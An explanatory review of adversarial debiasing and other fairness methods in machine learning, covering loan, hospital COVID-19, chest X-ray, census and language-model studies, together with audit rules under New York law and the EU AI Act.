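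Once the model is in use, the lender won't know who repays for months or years, but it can watch approval rates in the meantime. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor for this. In each period, the monitor adds to a running total the amount by which the gap in approval rates exceeds 11 percentage points (a 10-point limit plus one point of slack), and it raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 13 points adds two each time, so the alarm comes in the sixth period. A lender that judged each period separately might dismiss all six gaps as noise.

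The monitor has been tried only on simulated changes. Nine of the 21 models in that simulation set it off within two steps because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. This lender's model starts with a 16-point gap in approvals, so its monitor should flag changes from 16 points. A lasting change would be a reason to send the model through the pipeline again with new test data.

### Training and certifying on the same thing

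The main error in using adversarial debiasing is to certify a model with the same metric, groups and records used to train it. A good result then shows that the training procedure worked, but not that the model will be fair to new applicants.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives an example of reusing training records. It describes models that predict students' results, with a separate cutoff for each sex to make positive predictions equally common. One model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), had memorised its training records perfectly. Choosing cutoffs on those same records widened the gap on new students from 24 points to 36, while choosing them on records held back from training reduced it to less than one point. Simpler models had memorised less, and for them cutoffs chosen on held-back records gave somewhat smaller improvements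 than cutoffs chosen on training records.

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) asked more generally whether debiased models stay fair on new data. They ran nine experiments with three debiasing methods and repeated each on 100 splits of the data. Fairness on the test data varied widely in nearly all the experiments, and in many splits the debiased model was less fair than the original. In four experiments, no method reached full fairness. The main results are plots, so they don't give an overall failure rate.

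Some of these failures have a simpler cause than overfitting. Six of the experiments measured fairness by precision, or by the equivalent rate among negative predictions. Two of the three methods are designed to achieve demographic parity or equalized odds, which conflict with equal precision when base rates differ between groups, so these methods could have worked as intended and still failed the fairness test.

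Agrawal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the variation. They proved that enforcing fairness adds variance in inverse proportion to each group's share of the data. Other things being equal, a group that makes up 5% of the data adds ten times as much variance as one that makes up 50%. They suggest partial debiasing, which gave fairer results on new data in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method.

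*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar overfitting in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data with several fairness penalties. The networks were fairer on their training data than on new data, especially when there were few training records, and some penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. Drawing half of every training batch from each group helped. With 2,500 training records, it cut one method's gap between men's and women's average scores on new data from 2.6 points to 0.3.

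Neither study tested adversarial debiasing, so the evidence that it overfits in this way is indirect. But like the methods they did test, it fits a fairness goal to a limited set of training records, so developers have no good reason to assume it avoids the problem.

Testing a model on the same metric used to tune it can also hide harm. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a method that changes a model's least certain decisions to favour the disadvantaged group. Tuned for demographic parity, the method worsened both accuracy and demographic parity in 1.3% of runs, but both accuracy and a measure of equalized odds in 22.6%.

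*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites an earlier finding that reducing bias for one protected attribute can increase it for others. A lender that has debiased its model for sex should therefore also test it for bias by ethnicity and age.

### Reweighting and group thresholds

Developers have simpler ways to close a fairness gap, such as reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. In the original loan example, 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, each group would contain 500 of them. Group B has 400, so each counts as 1.25 people (500/400). Group A has 600, so each counts as 0.83 (500/600). The developer then trains the model in the usual way.

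The developer sets group thresholds after training by choosing a different cutoff for each group. A related method, equalized-odds post-processing, randomly changes some of the trained model's decisions, with different probabilities for each group.

Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods on eight tasks, using seven kinds of model and 50 repetitions. The table shows the average rank of three of these methods, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. "Best trade-off" is the share of comparisons in which a method achieved the best balance of fairness and performance. If several methods tied for best, each was counted.

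| | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 16% |
| Reweighting | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 13% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4% |

Adversarial debiasing kept accuracy high but narrowed the gaps less than the other two methods did. Its results depended heavily on the task. It had the best trade-off in 63% of comparisons for race in the COMPAS data, but in none of the comparisons for four of the other tasks. Reweighting was the most reliable. In 77% of runs, it either improved both fairness and performance or lost less performance than a crude baseline would have. No method was best in every case, and across all 17 methods, both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of the runs.

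In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that such comparisons can mislead when the methods start from different models. A method may look good only because its underlying model is more accurate. To address this, they removed the fairness constraint from every finished model by resetting its group thresholds to maximize accuracy. They then took the most accurate of these models and set new thresholds for each level of fairness.

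Across 11,000 trained models and six datasets, Cruz and Hardt found that this simple procedure matched or beat every other method they tested. They chose the thresholds on validation data and measured results on separate test data. This agrees with a 2016 proof by Hardt and colleagues that adjusting thresholds is a nearly optimal way to equalise error rates if a model's scores are nearly as good as possible. But Cruz and Hardt didn't test adversarial debiasing, and they used only tabular data, not images or text.

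*FFB* included adversarial debiasing in a benchmark of 45,079 runs. The method's results were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Strengthening the fairness setting usually made models fairer with the other methods, but had no reliable effect with this one. *FFB* used gradient reversal, so the version with the projection term might perform better.

Two newer benchmarks also favour simple methods, though neither result concerns adversarial debiasing. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports that, on the Adult data, decision rules applied after training clearly beat a method that builds fairness into training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that reweighting worked well on artificial records generated to protect privacy.

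Group thresholds have a serious legal drawback, because the lender must know each applicant's group and treat people with equal scores differently. US law forbids lenders to consider race or sex when deciding on a loan, and it also bans such cutoffs in employment tests. An adversarially trained model doesn't need the group as an input when it scores applicants, although it may still infer it. The same is true of a model trained with reweighting, which needs no second network, so it makes sense to try reweighting first.

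### Toolkits and use in practice

Two free toolkits, AIF360 (created by IBM) and Fairlearn (begun at Microsoft), implement adversarial debiasing differently. AIF360 closely follows the 2018 method. It trains its own small neural network, so it can't repair a model the lender already has. It gives the adversary the true outcome, which makes equalized odds the target. The adversary's weight, $\alpha$, is 0.1 by default and stays constant during training. Fairlearn lets users supply their own networks, choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, and change $\alpha$ during training.

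Defrance and colleagues checked how well the toolkits document their methods. They found that readers need advanced knowledge of the field to work out which kinds of data both adversarial versions suit and whether they guarantee fairness. For the AIF360 version, readers also need this knowledge to work out which models the method works with. A developer could easily assume from the word "debiasing" that the method guarantees an unbiased result.

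There is little public evidence of how often lenders or hospitals use adversarial debiasing. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To reduce bias, about 38% changed the training data, the most common approach, and 17% adjusted the finished model's predictions. Some of the projects dealt with credit approval, but shared code doesn't show what banks use. Chen and colleagues cite a UK government review which found that most banks use logistic regression and random forests for decisions such as credit scoring, because these are easier to explain. Adversarial debiasing suits logistic regression but not random forests. In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from research, including a study of UK hospital records.

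### What audit rules and standards require

New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's AI Act both call for some form of bias testing, but neither requires adversarial debiasing or any other particular remedy.

Under the New York law, an independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios each year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer then publishes a summary. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't cover age, disability or error rates. If the lender's model were a hiring tool, the audit would include its ratio of 0.74 but not its good result on equal opportunity. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even though pooling hid large gaps in the pymetrics records.

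The EU's AI Act classes hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article does not specify a fairness metric or tolerance. An amendment moved the start of these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

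Article 10 is about data, while adversarial debiasing changes the model. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Commission requested a standard, prEN 18283, to help developers meet the Act's data requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026, and its scope includes bias from an algorithm's design as well as bias in data. The draft has no legal force, but if the Commission accepts the final version, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

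A related draft on data quality deals with the reuse of test data. Its June 2025 version has a heading on the independence of testing data, according to Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Davenport leads the group writing both drafts.

The standard may still leave the hardest choice to developers. It covers bias that a system's provider and user don't want "according to their specification", which suggests that they must define unwanted bias themselves. Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* describes why a standards body might hesitate to do this for them. Critics say that such bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle moral questions alone, and that groups with opposing interests may be unable to agree. A lender that follows the standard might therefore still have to justify choosing equal opportunity and a tolerance of five points.

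## Whether fairness carries over to new populations and sites

A hospital that buys a model needs to know whether the model will be fair to the hospital's own patients, who may differ from those in the training data. The evidence suggests that a small fairness gap at one site is a poor predictor of the gap at another. Adversarial debiasing sometimes still helps at a new site, but usually less than it did in the original tests.

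### How a population can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The loan example shows how a shift can create a gap even if the model stays the same.

Sometimes the mix of applicants differs in a new region, but applicants with the same credit history are as likely to repay as before. Researchers call this covariate shift, and it can make a model's true positive rates unequal across groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 95% of repayers with a long credit history and 70% of repayers with a short one. In the region where the lender trained it, 80% of repayers in both groups have long histories, so the true positive rate is 90% in each. In a new region, the share is still 80% in group A but only 40% in group B, so group B's true positive rate falls to 80%.

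Sometimes only the base rates change. In the earlier example, a local employer closed and fewer people in group B could repay, but the model still approved 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. These approval rates stay the same when the model's inputs are distributed as before among repayers and among defaulters.

The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. If many people in group B work in an industry that starts to collapse, a steady job no longer predicts repayment as well for them. The model will then approve more people in group B who go on to default.

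Moving a model to a new region or hospital can cause all of these changes at once, so a guarantee that covers only one of them may offer little protection.

### What survives a change in base rates

Parikh and colleagues proved that when only base rates change, class-conditional invariance (which compares people with the same outcome) still holds, but marginal invariance (which compares whole groups) does not.

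A fixed model gives the same inputs the same representation. If repayers in each group have the same range of inputs as before, their representations still match across groups, and the same goes for defaulters. But a group's overall distribution is a mixture of the two. Writing $Z$ for the representation and $\pi_G$ for the base rate in group $G$,

$$P(Z \mid G) = \pi_G\, P(Z \mid Y=1, G) + (1-\pi_G)\, P(Z \mid Y=0, G).$$

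If $\pi_G$ changes in one group, that group's mixture changes and no longer matches the other's.

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan, and a model approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It approves 55% of each group, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. If group B's repayment rate falls to 30%, the model approves 41% of group B. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity fails because the groups' approval rates differ by 14 points.

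Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates across groups, then widened the difference in base rates in the test data. Under marginal invariance, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the demographic parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

When only the base rates change, a model keeps its error rates whether or not it was debiased. This is a good reason to choose equalized odds over demographic parity if base rates are likely to change, but it isn't a reason to debias.

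The experiment also met the proof's condition by design, because the researchers changed the base rates by removing records, which left the remaining people looking the same. In practice, other things often change along with the base rates. The researchers give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one group because doctors update the diagnostic criteria. If the new criteria include milder cases, patients with the disease will look different on average, and the guarantee no longer applies. The models also used normalizing flows, which came closer to invariance than adversarial training did.

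### COVID-19 screening at four hospital trusts

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (2023), Yang, Soltan and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on emergency patients at four hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. Their model used vital signs and routine blood tests to predict whether a patient had COVID-19, and they wanted it to work equally well for every ethnic group.

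All the training data came from Oxford. The positive cases were 701 patients who tested positive in the first wave. The negative cases came from before the pandemic because early tests missed some infections, which made negative results from the first wave unreliable. The researchers matched each positive case with 20 negative ones of similar age.

The adversary received the predictor's score and the patient's true COVID-19 status, and tried to guess the patient's ethnicity. This is the 2018 design for equalized odds, with more than two groups. Yang and colleagues changed the predictor's loss to

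$$L = L_P + \frac{L_P}{L_A} - \alpha L_A,$$

where the middle term is new. It is large when the adversary guesses well, and the predictor can shrink it by improving its own predictions or by making the adversary's worse. With $L_P = 0.5$ and $L_A = 0.2$, for example, the term is 2.5. Once $L_P$ has fallen to 0.1 and $L_A$ has risen to 1, it is only 0.1, and the loss is close to the usual one.

The new loss term is meant to push training in the right direction at the start. But the argument for it assumes the adversary is accurate from the beginning, and an adversary that has learned nothing yet would have a high loss. The main comparison is also with an ordinary network, not with adversarial training under the usual loss, so it doesn't show how much the new term helped.

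The researchers set the model's threshold to detect 90% of cases, then tested the model on Oxford patients from the second wave and on patients from Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. To compare several ethnic groups at once, they measured the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates and of their false positive rates, both of which would be zero under equalized odds.

| | Oxford, second wave | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
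|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,857 | 37,896 | 10,293 | 1,177 |
| Patients with COVID-19 | 2,012 | 2,005 | 439 | 144 |
| Spread of true positive rates, ordinary model | 0.0387 | 0.0490 | 0.0985 | 0.0964 |
| Spread of true positive rates, adversarial model | 0.0224 | 0.0480 | 0.0975 | 0.0954 |
| Spread of false positive rates, ordinary model | 0.0574 | 0.0361 | 0.0510 | 0.1039 |
| Spread of false positive rates, adversarial model | 0.0539 | 0.0361 | 0.0387 | 0.0970 |

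The spread of true positive rates fell by 42% at Oxford but by only 1% to 2% at the outside trusts, so debiasing made detection of COVID-19 barely more equal there. The spread of false positive rates fell more at two of the outside trusts (24% at Birmingham and 7% at Bedfordshire) than at Oxford (6%), and did not change at Portsmouth. Debiasing had little effect on accuracy, lowering the AUC by 0.01 at most.

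#### The small groups behind the figures

These comparisons rest on very few patients. Only 25 of the 701 positive cases in the training data were Black and 22 were South Asian. The published tables don't break down positive cases at the test sites by ethnic group. If COVID-19 was equally common in every group at each trust, the test data contain about 25 Black patients with COVID-19 at Oxford, ten at Portsmouth and four at Bedfordshire. The real numbers may be higher, because Black patients were 1.2% of Oxford's pre-pandemic patients but 3.6% of its first-wave cases.

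If a model detects 86% of cases, a rate measured on 25 patients will typically be off by seven percentage points by chance, and one measured on four patients by 17 points. The standard deviation also gives every ethnic group equal weight, so a group with four cases affects it as much as a group with 1,500. Chance could therefore easily produce spreads of two to ten points in a model with equal true positive rates across groups. Even the improvement at Oxford is uncertain, since detecting one more case among 25 raises a group's rate by four points.

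Yang and colleagues report that adversarial training changed the model's predictions significantly (p < 0.0001), but this doesn't show that they became fairer.

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), much of the same team, used the three outside trusts again in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*. This time they included second-wave patients in the training data and left out anyone whose recorded ethnicity was unknown, mixed or other.

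| Spread of true positive rates | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| Adversarial network | 0.050 | 0.072 | below 0.001 |

At Bedfordshire, adversarial debiasing had almost no effect in the earlier paper and produced almost perfect equality in the later one. The change in training data may explain some of the difference, but with so few cases, chance probably explains much of it.

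The later paper's main proposal was reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. The reward was larger for a correct prediction about a patient from a rare ethnic group. This model had the smallest spread of true positive rates at Portsmouth (0.047) and Birmingham (0.057), but at Portsmouth it wrongly flagged 49% of the patients without COVID-19, compared with 37% for the ordinary network.

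#### Removing differences between hospitals

In the earlier paper, Yang and colleagues also used an adversary to reduce differences between the trusts. They trained a model on patients from all four trusts while training the adversary to predict which trust each patient had attended. The spread of true positive rates across trusts fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, and the spread of false positive rates fell from 0.0529 to 0.0480. But the test patients came from the same four trusts, so the result provides little evidence about how the model would perform at a fifth.

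### Chest X-rays from six collections

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a different team, carried out a much larger test. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering every combination of:

- four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or finding nothing wrong;
- four protected attributes: age, race, sex, and sex and race together;
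- six training methods;
- 12 settings and three random starts for each method.

They then tested the models on five other collections, three from the United States, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. These differed from the Boston images in many ways. For example, an enlarged heart appeared in 2.5% of images in one US collection and 22.6% of those from Vietnam.

The fairness gap in this study is the difference between groups in underdiagnosis, or how often a model calls an ill patient healthy. For example, it compares how often the model misses an enlarged heart in Black and white patients. Underdiagnosis is one of the two error rates in equalized odds.

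On the Boston data, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Several debiasing methods greatly reduced such gaps with little loss of accuracy. One of them, DANN, trains the representation against an adversary through gradient reversal. But the fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, as the impossibility results would suggest.

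#### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict from fairness in Boston. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on the outside data. The correlation was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in three more.

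Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, fairness across age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with fairness elsewhere, so a hospital could safely choose the model that was fairest in Boston. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for fairness across combined sex and race groups was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A simple calculation explains how a fair model can become unfair. For men and women,

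$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (\text{change in women's error rate} - \text{change in men's error rate}).$$

Yang and colleagues describe an ordinary model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays that show nothing wrong. At Stanford, the rates at which it called ill women and ill men healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, this error was 3.9 points more common for women than at Stanford and 0.8 points more common for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Debiasing on Stanford's data could have reduced only the original 0.1-point gap.

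#### Choosing a model without outside data

Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will use their model. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways of choosing a model from the Boston data alone. They considered only models that were nearly as accurate as the best ordinary one, and compared each choice with the model that was fairest on the outside data.

Models chosen because their representations revealed least about the protected attribute had smaller fairness gaps outside Boston than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston, on average across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. DANN also had the lowest average gap on outside data among the six training methods, even when the researchers picked each method's model by its gap in Boston.

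These averages are useful evidence for reducing group information, but the study overstates their certainty. It reports a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the comparison between the two ways of choosing a model. A rank test on 42 results per method couldn't produce a p-value that small. The researchers apparently ran the test on 1,000 resampled averages, in which case more resampling would shrink the p-value without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also overlap, since they reuse the same patients and models.

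The evidence on race is especially narrow. Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so all the results about race on outside data come from Stanford. The tests in Spain and Vietnam covered only age and sex.

#### Why DANN might help without hiding group membership

DANN's success seems to conflict with the argument that removing group information can make a model less fair. DANN also did better than its class-conditional version, which is surprising because that version has the stronger guarantee when base rates change.

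Parikh and colleagues attributed such improvements to incomplete removal, which would resolve the conflict. Training may have made the models rely less on sex or race as a shortcut but left in place the signs of disease that differ between groups.

Both sets of X-ray results fit this. Among Yang and colleagues' models, those that contained less information about group membership were usually better. In the edema tests, moderate removal of this information equalized error rates better than strong removal.

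But Yang and colleagues measured group information with a linear probe, so a model that scored well on their test could still contain group information that a more flexible classifier would find. Neither study directly tests the explanation on outside data. A direct test would require training models with several strengths of removal, checking them with strong probes, and comparing their fairness gaps at new hospitals.

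### Census data from a later generation

Researchers can use the Adult dataset to test whether fairness lasts over time, because newer US census data contain similar information. In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained models on Adult, which dates from the 1990s, and tested them on data from 2014 and 2015. The protected attribute was sex, and they measured unfairness as the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

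| | Accuracy on Adult | Total gap on Adult | Total gap in 2014 | Total gap in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 86.1% | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 85.2% | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| LAFTR | 86.0% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| CUMA | 85.3% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

Adversarial debiasing reduced the total gap by 9.5 points on Adult, 6.0 points in 2014 and 4.5 points in 2015, so a little under half of the benefit remained in the last test. (Another table in the paper gives the method's 2015 gap as 12.4, which would leave only a quarter of the benefit, but the paper's text matches the lower gap used here.) LAFTR, which produces fair representations for other people's models, had no benefit left by 2015.

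Wang and colleagues conclude that even slight shifts can easily break the fairness that existing methods achieve. Their other experiments are less discouraging. In one, they trained models on photographs of young faces and tested them on older faces. Adversarial debiasing lowered the total gap between people labelled "chubby" and others from 37.4 to 33.3 on young faces, and from 40.5 to 36.5 on older ones. The gaps were larger on older faces, but debiasing reduced them by almost the same amount. The benefit also persisted when they added a little random noise to crime statistics, though that is probably an easier test than two decades of social and economic change.

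#### Matching how sensitive the groups are

Wang and colleagues developed CUMA (curvature matching) to keep models fair when the data change. It builds on the observation that two groups can have the same average loss but differ in how quickly that loss rises under such a change.

In a simplified picture, a small change of size $d$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, where the curvature $c$ measures how sharply the loss bends. Suppose two groups start with equal loss, but one has a curvature of 1 and the other a curvature of 4. If $d$ is 0.5, the loss rises by 0.125 in the first group and by 0.5 in the second, four times as much. Wang and colleagues found that curvature was often much larger in the minority group.

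CUMA therefore adds a term to the adversarial loss:

$$L = L_P - \alpha L_A + \gamma L_C,$$

where $L_C$ measures how much the distribution of curvature differs between the groups, and $\gamma$ sets how much this matters. It needs no data from the new population.

CUMA had the smallest gaps in the census test, about two points below adversarial debiasing in both later years. But its results varied by about one point across three training runs, and the paper doesn't give a range for the other methods. Adversarial debiasing has varied by much more than two points on Adult in other studies, so this lead could disappear on a rerun.

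#### Focusing on the least fair regions

A model can have a small gap overall but a large gap within a few subgroups. In *On the Fairness ROAD*, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with the 2018 method on Adult and COMPAS still had large gaps in approval-type decisions in some age bands, especially those with few people.

Such a hidden gap can become important in a new place. Suppose both groups have the same mix of ages, and the gap between them is 2 points among people under 60 and 20 points among older people. If 5% of people are over 60, the overall gap is 2.9 points. In a town where 40% are over 60, it is 9.2 points, although neither the model nor the gap within each age group has changed.

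ROAD gives more weight in the adversary's loss to people whose group the adversary can easily guess. In its simpler version, called BROAD, the weight for person $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{e^{-L_i/\tau}}{\text{average of } e^{-L_j/\tau} \text{ in the same group}},$$

where $L_i$ is the adversary's loss on that person and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Suppose a group has three people, with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. With $\tau = 0.5$, their weights are about 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so training concentrates on the person whose group is easiest to guess. With $\tau = 5$, the weights are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, which is close to ordinary adversarial debiasing. ROAD itself uses a third network to set the weights, which encourages similar people to get similar weights.

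Grari and colleagues repeated the census test with several methods. CUMA was slightly ahead on the original Adult data, but ROAD balanced accuracy and equalized odds best on the 2014 and 2015 data. They present these results only as plots, with curves that show the best balance each method reached across many settings. A developer in the 1990s could not have known which setting would work best twenty years later.

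Enforcing fairness within small regions can also reduce accuracy. In one test on law students' records, accuracy was 72% for an ordinary model and 60% for both ROAD and the 2018 method. CUMA and ROAD each preserved fairness best in their own developers' tests, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be more convincing.

#### Controlled changes in the inputs

Census data from different decades differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which change made a model perform worse. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, instead created a shift whose size they could control. They found the direction in which people's inputs varied most and made people at one end of it more likely to be in the test data. As they increased the shift on a small version of the Adult dataset, both the error rate and the equalized-odds gap of adversarial debiasing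 rose substantially.

The method still had some benefit. In one comparison with shifted data, its accuracy differed between men and women by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network, though its error rate was slightly higher (18.4% versus 17.7%).

Havaldar and colleagues also studied shifts that affect only one group, as in the earlier example where credit histories became shorter only in group B. They point out that collecting inputs from the new region and training the model to represent both groups similarly there can fail. Group B's new applicants would then resemble group A's in the model's representations, so the model would judge them mainly by what it had learned from group A's past loans. Those judgements will be wrong if credit history means something different in the two groups.

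Their own method uses inputs, but not outcomes, from about 50 people in the new population. It matches the groups' representations among these people and pushes the model to make confident predictions about those who look unlike the training data. In the comparison above, it had an error rate of 14.8% and an accuracy difference of 3.0 points. The method assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. If it has, the method could make the model more confident in predictions that are no longer correct.

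### Checking a model where people will use it

None of these methods can prepare a model for every possible change, so a hospital has to test the model on its own patients. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring its performance in each group for as long as it is in use. They note that in 2024 the US regulator of medical devices did not require external validation of clinical AI.

A hospital may also need its own threshold. With the threshold chosen at Oxford, the COVID-19 models wrongly flagged about 18% of uninfected patients at Bedfordshire but 33% to 37% at Portsmouth. Jenny Yang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold separately at each site. That would make the overall error rates more consistent across sites, but it would change the error rates for every ethnic group, so the hospital would have to test fairness again.

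But a single hospital may never see enough patients to do this well. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point gap takes about 680 positive cases in each group. The Bedfordshire data include 36 Black patients from three months in early 2021. Even if a third of them had COVID-19, the trust would need about 14 years at that pace to see 680 cases. Several hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, but a pooled average could hide a large gap at one of them, as it did for the hiring tools.

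## Whether reducing one bias in a language model changes others

Reducing one bias in a language model can reduce or increase others. Most of the evidence comes from methods other than adversarial debiasing, which is hard to apply to a model that writes text. Some studies test whether debiasing carries over to another task, while others test whether it carries over to another protected attribute or to another wording of the same request.

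### Why written text is a harder case

The developer of a loan model can give the adversary the true outcome of each loan, but there is no equivalent for a reference letter written by a language model. *BiasEdit* (2025), a paper on editing language models, notes that bias datasets with correct answers are "extremely lacking" for generated text.

Group membership is also often what the text is about. A model that couldn't represent gender could not reliably choose the right pronoun for someone's grandmother. A hate speech filter shouldn't flag the sentence "I am a Muslim", but it has to recognise an attack on Muslims. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tried adversarial debiasing on this problem in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, and the resulting classifiers did not work properly.

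The same language model is used for many tasks, and writing about men and women in the same tone may be right for short biographies but wrong for a summary of research on pregnancy.

### An adversary added to word prediction

Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, replaced the missing outcome with word prediction, the task that language models already train on. They continued training BERT, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words, on the first sentences of online biographies. Meanwhile, an adversary was trained to predict from BERT's representation whether each biography was about a man or a woman. Gradient reversal, as in DANN, trained BERT to predict the hidden words while making gender harder for the adversary to detect. A control model got extra training without the adversary.

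The models then completed the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women. Automatic classifiers rated the tone of each completion and the regard it expressed for the person. The table gives z-scores for the difference between the sexes. A score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | Original BERT | Extra training only | Adversary, $\lambda = 1$ | Adversary, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
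| Negative tone | 2.81 | 3.30 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| Positive tone | 5.43 | 2.61 | 3.02 | 2.25 |
| Negative regard | 1.43 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Positive regard | 4.20 | 4.34 | 0.56 | 2.30 |

The adversary helped with negative tone and positive regard. Most of the improvement in positive tone came from the extra training, since the control improved about as much. The debiased models predicted words almost as well as the control. But a z-score measures how sure one can be that a difference exists, not how large it is, so the table doesn't show how differently the models still wrote about men and women. Ernst and colleagues treated and measured only gender bias, so their results don't show what happened to other biases.

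### An adversary without group labels

Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, trained an adversary without knowing anyone's group. Their method assumes that a model is taking a shortcut on an example if a second classifier can predict whether the model will be right without seeing the correct answer. Orgad and Belinkov had used the same idea in BLIND, which gives such examples less weight and isn't adversarial. MABR works as follows:

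1. A detector at each layer of the model predicts from the representation whether the model's answer will be right.
2. The procedure flags examples on which a detector is confident, and every example that the model gets wrong.
3. An adversary at each layer guesses whether an example is flagged, and gradient reversal trains the model to prevent this.

Yin and colleagues tested MABR on two classification tasks. When BERT classified the sentiment of tweets, MABR reduced the gap in true positive rates between African American English and mainstream English from 0.243 to 0.137, while accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. When BERT predicted occupations from biographies, the gap between men and women fell from 0.135 to 0.101, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.7%. When Yin and colleagues kept the detectors but replaced the adversary with extra weight on flagged examples, the gaps were 0.168 and 0.131,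 so the adversary seems to account for much of the benefit.

MABR treats an example being easy to classify as a possible sign of bias, but "I love this phone" is easy to classify simply because "love" expresses positive sentiment. MABR doesn't target a particular attribute, so it might reduce several biases at once. The experiments can't show whether it does, because they measured only race in the tweets and only gender in the biographies. Both tasks were also classification tasks, so the experiments didn't test bias in generated text.

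### Whether debiasing survives further training

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task. If the effects of debiasing lasted through fine-tuning, developers could debias a model once and fine-tune it for many tasks.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning mostly didn't change the bias of the finished classifier. They used projection, not adversarial training, to remove a gender direction from the word representations of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from biographies. Removing the direction weakened the model's stereotypes about occupations before fine-tuning, but the finished classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise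 a surgeon's biography if it used "he" instead of "she". Even models that started from random numbers, with no pre-training, ended up with nearly the same pattern of gaps across the 28 occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

The fine-tuning data explained most of the gaps, since the classifiers did worse on women's biographies in occupations where women were rare. But balancing the number of men and women in each occupation barely helped, so the imbalance wasn't the only problem. Pre-training mattered more when the task was to detect toxic comments. Deleting every comment that mentioned certain groups from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without pre-training, probably because pre-trained models had already learned from the web to associate words like "gay" with insults.

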